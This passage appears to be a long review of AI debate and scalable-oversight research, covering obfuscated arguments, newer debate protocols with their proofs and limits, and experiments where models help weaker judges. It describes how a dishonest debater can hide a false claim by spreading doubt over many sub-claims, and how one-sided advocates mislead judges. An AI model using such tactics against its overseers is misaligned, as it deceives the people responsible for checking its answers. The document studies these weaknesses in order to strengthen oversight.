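After many repetitions, the debater may be defending something true. If not, it has collected many false claims to use as assumptions, which makes it easy to support a false answer.

Suppose the answer is false and the argument for it uses 20 independent sub-claims, each with a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The honest debater can be almost certain that the argument contains a false claim, but can't tell which one it is because each is equally likely to be false.

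If the judge could check these sub-claims directly, a random check would expose a false sub-claim half the time. The dishonest debater prevents this by defending each sub-claim with further sub-claims. The honest debater then has to guess correctly many times in a row to reach a false claim simple enough to check.

An example from formal logic shows how the dishonest debater can spread the doubt about a false claim F across many assertions. The debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F", written A ⇒ F. The second assertion is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions must be false. The debater then picks two more statements, B and C, each also 50% likely to be true, and defends A with B and B ⇒ A, and A ⇒ F with C and C ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

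| Claim | What it supports | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A ⇒ F | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A ⇒ F | A is true and C is false |

If A, B and C are independent, the four cases in the last column are equally likely, so each claim has a 75% chance of being true, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, exactly one of 1,024 claims is false, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

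### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The early theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time grows at a manageable rate as questions get longer. They proved that if the debaters play perfectly, this judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

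One example is counting all the primes below an enormous number. Alice gives a count for the whole range and one for its lower half. If the count for the whole range is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, an even larger class. It includes questions whose answers have proofs that can double in length with each symbol added to the question. A human could never read such a long proof, but debaters with unlimited computing power would find the step that mattered.

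Both results require the honest debater to know where the error is. Barnes and colleagues give a counting example in which the honest debater doesn't. The debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. They happen to know the true total for one large range. The dishonest debater claims a slightly higher total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves, so neither half looks wrong.

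Suppose the range contains 1,024 small pieces and the claimed total is 8 too high. After three splits, each part is too high by only 1, and after that, most of the counts can be correct. An honest debater who must guess which half to challenge will reach one of the 8 wrong pieces less than 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano now think the original hope was too optimistic. They argue that if the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only the conclusions it can verify. The corresponding complexity class, MA, contains questions for which a prover can write out a proof of manageable length that a verifier can check efficiently using random numbers. But if the debaters can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step, so an elaborate debate is unnecessary.

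Writing out the whole argument may be impossible even when the question is easy for the model. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument humans can check may be much longer than the model's own reasoning. It might have as many steps as there are items in the model's training data, while the model uses a quick shortcut it learned from that data. If the number of steps in the human version is the square of the number in the model's, for example, 10,000 steps become 100 million. Recursive debate was supposed to let the debaters avoid writing out every step.

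It is unclear how often this limit would matter in practice. One commenter on that post suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances people can recognise, since the errors have to be spread over many steps. Someone replied that factoring allows no partial progress, unlike the more common task of finding the best option. For example, a debater who proposes a restaurant may know that a longer search would turn up a better one, and an opponent with more time can usually win by finding it.

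Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and suggest that debates in some settings may tend towards it. This is a stronger claim than Barnes made to Filan. The physics debaters were people deliberately looking for weaknesses in the rules, so their success shows that the strategy can work, but not that training would find it. Models might be better at it than people, though, a possibility acknowledged in Barnes and Christiano's discussion with readers.

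### The same problem in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but it also breaks questions into smaller ones. One of the two researchers told a reader that its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of sub-questions that includes some the model cannot answer. Such a set can produce a wrong answer, and people cannot always tell it from a good set without working through every question.

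In the earlier example, a person split the question of whether a literature review was original and accurate into 8,000 small ones. Suppose the current model can tell that a review is unreliable from patterns it has seen in thousands of others, but doesn't know the answers to many of the 8,000 questions. Copies of the model guess at these, and one wrong guess about an important trial leads the person to approve the review. The mistake comes from the person's choice of questions, which don't draw on what the model knows, and not from any attempt to deceive.

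The inductive argument for amplification assumes that the person asks useful sub-questions, which requires knowing which questions matter and which ones the model can answer. A mistake in choosing sub-questions can spread to later models.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong without being able to show it

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning step by step, which debate is suited to checking, from knowledge gained by learning patterns from data. An expert can often have good reasons to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could follow and that would justify the same confidence. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience.

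Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One has learned from many problems that conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than adding up the forces. The other claims the opposite experience. In principle, the first debater could say how often the energy method had worked in each half of the training examples, and the opponent could challenge either figure. But a model does not keep a record of how well each method worked on each example, so neither debater could defend the figures.

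The honest debater may recognize an obfuscated argument from the same kind of experience, much as a physicist may feel that an approach is making a problem messier than it needs to be. The judge can't share that feeling, and a dishonest debater can claim to have it about an honest argument.

When nobody can find the flaw in an argument, closing the knowledge gap takes more than telling the judge that the answer is wrong. The judge can understand that claim but has no reason to believe it. An overseer who knew everything the model knew would reject the answer without having to find the faulty step, but the judge has to rely on evidence from the debate, where a true claim that the answer is wrong looks the same as a false one.

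Barnes has some hope that training will narrow this gap. Debate rewards models for reasoning they can explain, so they may keep track of their reasons better than people do. Barnes and Christiano have also considered *imitative generalization*, in which a developer searches for written guidance that captures what a model would otherwise learn as intuition. People judge whether the guidance is plausible and test how well it helps them label examples whose correct labels are already known.

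Suppose every husky in a set of training photos is standing in snow. A model might learn that snow means husky, but people who read that rule would find it implausible and prefer one about thick fur and pointed ears. For a subject as complicated as physics, the rules would have to be as easy to optimise as a neural network and still make sense to people. Barnes told Filan that they did not yet have a version of this that seemed likely to work.

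### A rater with no opponent

A fixed rater faces the same long arguments as a debate judge, but without an opponent to dispute them. Barnes and colleagues compare ordinary human evaluation to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. If the physicist gives a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step, a layperson who checks ten steps has a 1% chance of finding the error, the same as the debate judge, but nobody warns the layperson that the conclusion is false.

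The rater also gets no help with errors that an opponent could easily find. Suppose there are 100 long arguments for wrong answers, and an opponent could point out the mistake in 70 of them. A rater working alone would have to find all 100 mistakes. In a debate, the opponent would show the judge those 70 mistakes and object to the conclusions of the other 30 arguments.

Debate may make obfuscated arguments more common. When the rater has no help, a model can often earn approval with a simple error that looks right, so training puts little pressure on it to produce anything more elaborate. Once an opponent exposes the simple errors, a dishonest debater needs arguments whose flaws the opponent cannot find.

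## Debate rules that limit such arguments, and what they assume

Under the original rules, an honest debater has to know which step of the opponent's argument is wrong. Since 2023, theorists have proposed three sets of rules, or *protocols*, that let an honest debater with limited computing power win more often. But these protocols also leave some true answers without an argument that the rules allow.

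### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate without recursion. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other, Bob, reads it and names a wrong step, and a human checks only that step. If the argument has 10,000 steps, Bob may have to predict how the human would judge each one, but the human judges just one. Even with unlimited computing power, Alice cannot hide a false step from Bob, because he reads them all.

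Their motivating example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Someone who trains a model to write contracts cannot read every draft from start to finish, but could judge the one sentence that Bob disputes.

People disagree about many judgements, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the literature, leaves out one study as clearly flawed, and estimates that 75% of people would see the flaw. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

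Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a limit on their combined effect. If no human judgement shifts by more than a small probability δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of ratings then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The constants in the proof are still far from practical, since the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when K is 1.

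A more basic limitation is that the models must write out and read the whole argument. This is an obstacle when the version a person could check is vastly longer than the model's own reasoning, though not for a contract, which is already written down.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reintroduced recursion with *prover-estimator debate*, in which one debater, Alice, is the prover and the other, Bob, is the estimator.

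1. Alice gives an answer and splits the argument for it into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
3. Alice chooses one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debaters split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until a human can judge the last one directly.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts which way Bob is wrong and loses points when her prediction fails. Bob can also lose points by changing his position, because his estimates in each round are compared with those from the round before.

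Suppose Alice's answer is false and rests on ten sub-claims, all of them necessary. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the answer is certainly wrong and that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates fit together, because exactly one of the ten is false. Alice now has to pick a sub-claim and might say that 90% is too low. If a human then judges it, counting true as 1 and false as 0, Alice earns the verdict minus Bob's estimate. On average this comes to

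$$0.9\,(1 - 0.9) + 0.1\,(0 - 0.9) = 0$$

Saying that 90% is too high also earns nothing on average. Under the original rules, Bob would have had to guess which sub-claim was false, and he would usually have been wrong. Now Alice has to find a fault in Bob's estimates, which she cannot do without knowing where the flaw is.

Similarly, a code reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a complicated program but can often say where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want Alice to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if no single test proves much.

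### Why the honest side needs a stable argument

The same estimates are also a problem when Alice is honest. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob rates each at 90% and calls the answer certainly wrong. Bob is completely mistaken about the answer but only 10 percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice has little to gain by challenging one. If Bob spreads the error this way for three rounds, his error on each sub-claim shrinks to one in a thousand.

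The protocol therefore requires an honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

no matter how the changes are correlated. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims has a ρ of 10, because a single error in a random place changes each answer with probability 1/10 and always changes the conclusion. When ρ is small, Bob can defend a false estimate of the conclusion only by making large errors about sub-claims, which Alice can point out. Points are also worth more in later rounds, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses.

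Theorists call a protocol *complete* if an honest prover with a right answer can win, and *sound* if an opponent can beat a prover with a wrong answer. Prover-estimator debate needs stability only for completeness. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she loses, because the protocol has no way to distinguish unstable arguments from obfuscated ones.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

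The proof also assumes that Bob can do whatever Alice can. It builds Bob's strategy from repeated calls to Alice's, so Bob could find any flaw that Alice could. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving accepted that a stronger or very different Alice might hide things from Bob. The protocol therefore relies on there being no knowledge gap between the debaters.

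The protocol also has practical obstacles. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^{3q}, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round, and this factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions. The procedure that constructs Bob uses the true answers, so it proves that a good Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to train one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe misaligned incentives in the first end-to-end training test of the protocol.

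### Checking a random piece of evidence

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice again splits the question into sub-claims, but now also says which are true. Bob wins if he shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues there, until a human judges the last one.

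In the earlier example, a claim is true if and only if a majority of 99 papers support it. At most 49 papers can support a false claim, so if Alice cites 66 in support of one, she has misreported at least 17. Checking one cited paper at random therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 17/66, just over 1/4.

If Alice cites only 50 papers, Bob just has to show that a single error would change the result, and no longer has to look for the error.

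The measure behind both cases is *fractional block sensitivity*. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest sum of weights that achieves this:

$$\text{fbs} = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every overturning set } S$$

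When Alice cites 66 papers, every overturning set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each paper is enough. The sum of the weights, which is the sensitivity, is then 66/17, or about 3.9. When Alice cites 50, each paper can overturn the result alone and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the chance that he picks a false sub-claim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. The July 2026 paper shows that the sensitivity is also the smallest ρ for which an argument is ρ-stable.

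| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 99 papers support it, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

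The last column matters when the argument has three levels, because Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at each level. If the rules set a limit of 4, a single run exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64. The number of runs needed is then on the order of 4³ = 64, up to a logarithmic factor, and 293 runs are enough for a 99% chance of exposing the false answer. Each run ends in one human judgement. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 end points.

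A model could read 970,299 short claims, so at this size Alice could also write everything out, as in doubly-efficient debate. With ten levels, 4¹⁰ is about a million, but the full tree has about 9 × 10¹⁹ end points, too many for anyone to write out.

These rules also give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. The guarantees hold for each question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument, not know whether its sub-claims are true. The limit on sensitivity still excludes some true claims. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, Alice loses with this argument and has to find another.

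### A limit on what recursion can save

All three protocols treat human judgement as a *black box*. The debaters can ask or predict what a person would say about a question, but cannot use any knowledge of how the person arrives at the answer. Li and colleagues prove that, under this condition, no protocol for arguments split up in this way can do asymptotically better than theirs. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgement m times, where

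$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 90% reliability, this means at least 52 times.

To see why, suppose Alice's conclusion is true. Some set of end points could overturn it, but a checker who asks only a few questions will rarely ask about them. If the human answers at exactly those end points were changed to make the conclusion false, the checker would usually see the same answers and reach the same verdict.

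The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgement together with the judge's own decisions. A person can therefore make very few judgements, as in doubly-efficient debate, but only if Bob predicts the rest.

This limits recursion, which was supposed to let the overseer check an argument too large to read by following one path through it. If every sub-claim is necessary, ρ equals the number of sub-claims in each round, and ρ^d is the number of end points in the whole tree. Recursion then takes essentially as much work as checking the whole argument. If even the models cannot check the whole argument, the debate cannot confirm the conclusion, even if it is true and the models know it.

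The difficulty also arises without two debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols in which a single model proves its answer to a verifier. These protocols also require the result to survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers. In the most efficient version, if the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, spot-checking on the order of 100 of them is enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite an earlier proof that no such protocol works for every computation, because the verifier may have to check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

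Getting past the boundary would require more than the bare answers. Classical proof systems can verify huge computations because they have the program that defines the computation. Li and colleagues remark that the equivalent for human judgement would be reading the code of a person's mind, which they find implausible. Less may be enough. Chen and colleagues show that the verifier needs to query the source of answers only once if that source has the form of a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic function. A database can be converted into this form, but they do not show that human judgement has any comparable structure. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

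### How little the judge has to read

If Bob can always find the error, the judge has very little work to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a debate is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, then reads three more bits, the gate's value and its two inputs, and checks whether the value follows from the inputs. The total is about 23 bits, and a circuit a million times larger would need about 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this logarithmic growth holds for every problem that debate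 can efficiently decide when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The result is consistent with the lower bound, because the measure does not count the work an unlimited Bob does to find the faulty gate. It suggests that the judge's time need not be the bottleneck if the opponent is good enough at finding errors. The paper leaves open how many queries the judge would need if the debaters were limited, or if the question depended on human values instead of a circuit that everyone can inspect.

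### Whether training would find the honest strategy

The protocols guarantee that honest debaters can win, but training might not produce honest debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do not know in advance what the judge will accept. In each round a proposer gives an answer, a responder argues against it, and both learn the verdict but never the correct answer.

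In one of their examples, the proposer and responder debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and the proposer can support either answer with one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever the responder does, and the other makes the judge believe the responder. Suppose the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the responder agrees. The proposer wins every round and has no reason to change. A proposer that starts at random begins this way a quarter of the time, so the pair gets at least a quarter of all rounds wrong on average.

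The responder behaves this way because training rewards it for minimising its worst-case losses, and in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses it could have avoided. A responder trained this way contradicts the proposer, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds they play. But they construct a case where opposing debaters trained on this objective are still wrong half the time in the worst case, while debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge wants make at most one mistake.

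Each error by the judge can also cause several mistakes by the debaters. Lechner and colleagues build examples in which the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but make on the order of d × k mistakes when the judge gets k rounds wrong. In ordinary online learning, where a model normally sees the correct label after each prediction, k wrong labels lead to a total number of mistakes not much larger than k when k is large. The examples are artificial, so they do not show how often debate training would go wrong, but they rule out a general guarantee that a slightly unreliable judge does little damage.

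### A dispute about how much has changed

Barnes, who had helped identify the obfuscated argument problem, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. Barnes also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

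The researcher Jacob Pfau asked why, and suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Even then, Pfau said, the result should be significant news to most people who knew of the problem. Barnes answered that obfuscation had always been a completeness problem. A judge can ensure soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples.

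The later lower bound supports Barnes on this point. The honest physics arguments from 2020 had about 30 claims each before they were half finished. If all 30 are necessary, the sensitivity is 30, and no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can check them with much less work than going through them all. Prover-estimator debate still improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because it gives an exact condition under which an honest debater can win.

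Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscation may be rare in practice, because debaters who know something can usually find a short and stable argument for it. The people in the physics debates, for example, might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The other is that a protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part contained any flaw, as they would with the proof of a primality test.

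### Which arguments are stable enough

These rules are best suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as the claim that most trials of a drug show it works. Mathematical proofs are the worst fit, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important problems fall into one of these two groups, so that debaters could give the mathematical parts to a proof checker such as Lean and argue about the rest.

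The same material can support claims with low or high sensitivity. Suppose a literature review contains 8,000 checkable details and Alice says that 7,920 of them are right. If the claim is that at least 7,200 are right, 721 of the details she calls right would have to be wrong to overturn it, so the sensitivity is about 11. If Alice instead says that all 8,000 are right and that is the claim, a single error would overturn it, so the sensitivity is 8,000.

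Extra evidence can make a delicate argument more stable. An earlier version of prover-estimator debate used majority votes over several independent pieces of evidence for each sub-claim. The judge cannot confirm that the pieces are independent by looking at each one. The paper acknowledged this difficulty, and the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines it further. Suppose 66 papers support a false claim, all of them use the same faulty dataset, and each looks sound on its own. Every random check then succeeds, and Alice wins. The sensitivity is still 3.9, because it measures how many errors would overturn the count, not whether the count reliably indicates the truth.

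Consistent mistakes by the judge have the same effect. When a reader asked what would happen if people always found pessimistic claims unlikely, Irving replied that such a bias can corrupt the full argument before debate shortens it.

Alice must also know the answers to the sub-claims. A model that recognises an unreliable review from patterns in thousands of other reviews may have no such argument. Pfau proposed a test of this kind, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. They would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

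Many safety questions have the least favourable form. The claim that a million lines of code contain nothing dangerous is false if they contain a single backdoor, and random checks on a few hundred lines would almost certainly miss it. An honest Alice could still win by writing out an argument that covers the whole program, if Bob can read all of it and would recognise a backdoor.

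## Experiments on judges who get help from models

Debate theorists have worked out when an honest debater can win. Experimenters have mostly tested a more limited form of help, in which a judge reads one critique or a short debate about an answer and then decides. In these experiments, nobody breaks the question into smaller ones and repeats the process, as a recursive scheme would.

### Finding evidence and supplying understanding

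Researchers began with critiques written by models, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that these critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for code in 2024. The critics sometimes described problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but gave answers that were harder to criticise, so better critiques do not necessarily let the judge keep finding flaws as models grow.

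The early debate experiments used reading questions from QuALITY. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, who could read a passage that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for an answer unopposed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues obtained a similar result with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges did better than model judges, and judges did better when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness.

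In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where judges could see everything. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than on tasks where some information was hidden from judges, and judges who saw a debate did not reliably do better than judges who answered alone.

This difference matters because a judge who cannot read the passage lacks facts rather than understanding. The debaters, who have read the story, can quote the relevant sentence, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine. No such check exists for a debater's explanation of a program bug that the judge cannot spot. Success with hidden passages therefore shows that debaters can find facts for a judge, but it is much weaker evidence that they can make up for a judge's lack of understanding.

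### People judging unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed 507 judgements from people who were not experts in the topics debated. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then decided they were not viable.

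A judge first chose one of two statements and reported their confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge chose again. In consultancy, one copy defended either the true or the false statement while the judge asked questions.

| What the judges received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate (consultancy) | 51.25% | 48.75% |
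| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate and both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The last two rows show group decisions, which the researchers calculated afterwards from individual judges' answers. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

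The size of the benefit is less certain than the first and last figures suggest. The debate percentages come from 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 afterwards. By chance, this group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had all guessed again at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise would be more than half of the improvement. Another group, who read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic, were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

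Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore train on only the more confident judgements, though this would mean discarding many others. This would be risky with consultancy, which made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

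Results for weaker models were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even so, most of these models were far more accurate than the people, so the contrast in the paper's title refers only to who improved.

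Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably already knew many facts that the people did not. The questions required specialised facts but little extended reasoning, so the results do not show whether people could follow a debate about a long proof or a complicated program. No experts had verified the statements.

### How well consultancy represents RLHF

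Carro and colleagues use consultancy to imitate the signal that RLHF gets from its raters. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, one model makes its case and nobody points out its mistakes.

The main difference is that experimenters usually assign the consultant a side, which is wrong half the time, while an ordinary policy chooses its own answer. If a policy is right 80% of the time and the rater believes everything it says, the rater's verdicts will also be right 80% of the time. With an assigned consultant, the same rater would be right only 50% of the time. Accuracy under assigned consultancy is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy of real ratings.

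Consultancy is more informative about false positives, because it shows how often a capable advocate can persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. Even this may be too optimistic about RLHF, because the consultant is only instructed to be persuasive, whereas a policy is trained over many rounds on what its raters approve. However, an RLHF rater often compares two responses, and one may expose a mistake in the other. The poor result for consultancy is a reason to be wary of one-sided advice, but it does not measure what a developer would lose by using RLHF instead of debate.

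In *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use, and Elasky and colleagues chose it as their comparison.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic could help a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

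They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For right answers, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A second F1 score measures how well the judge identifies wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge who accepted every puzzle answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score on wrong answers would be zero.

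Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds three pairings on mathematics and reports improvements in five of the eight.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its author's defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
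|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
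| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Nearly all the improvement came from a single critique, and the rebuttals that followed rarely changed the verdict. The table also shows that whether debate seems to help depends on what it is compared with. On mathematics, gpt-oss counts as a success because the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate only undid the harm from the one-sided defence.

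In the original three successful pairings, most of the benefit came from fewer false positives. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters because training rewards a model for wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge without a critic, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge. It had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts on code without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the results don't show which one matters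 more.

Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on trusting the critic. On code, the stronger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably accepting much of the critic's output without checking it. If so, a critic that is usually right would improve the judge's verdicts without helping it understand the answer.

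A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept about half of all answers, so debate might look better just because it makes judges accept fewer answers. The team checked this for the stronger Qwen pairing on code and found that random judges with the same acceptance rates would have differed by about one point, while the actual difference was 14. The commenter also said that a critic with no reason to mislead is more like an elaborate grader than an opponent in a debate. That objection still stands, because the experiment shows that a sincere second opinion can help, but an untrustworthy model might not give one.

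### Letting the models settle a disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models that disagree cooperate openly. The models look for the point on which their answers depend, examine the evidence, and may adopt each other's answer. If they agree, the judge normally accepts the result. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

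An invented example shows how this can happen even if the judge gets no better. Suppose 100 disputes each have one right answer, and the judge can only guess between the two sides. Debate then produces about 50 right verdicts. Now suppose the models change their answers in some disputes, so that they agree on the right answer in 50 and on the wrong one in 20. If the judge guesses in the other 30, about 65 verdicts will be right, and the improvement comes entirely from the models' changed answers.

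Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Their method is therefore useful for combining the knowledge of cooperative models. It protects less against errors that both models share, since the judge is likely to accept an answer they agree on.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

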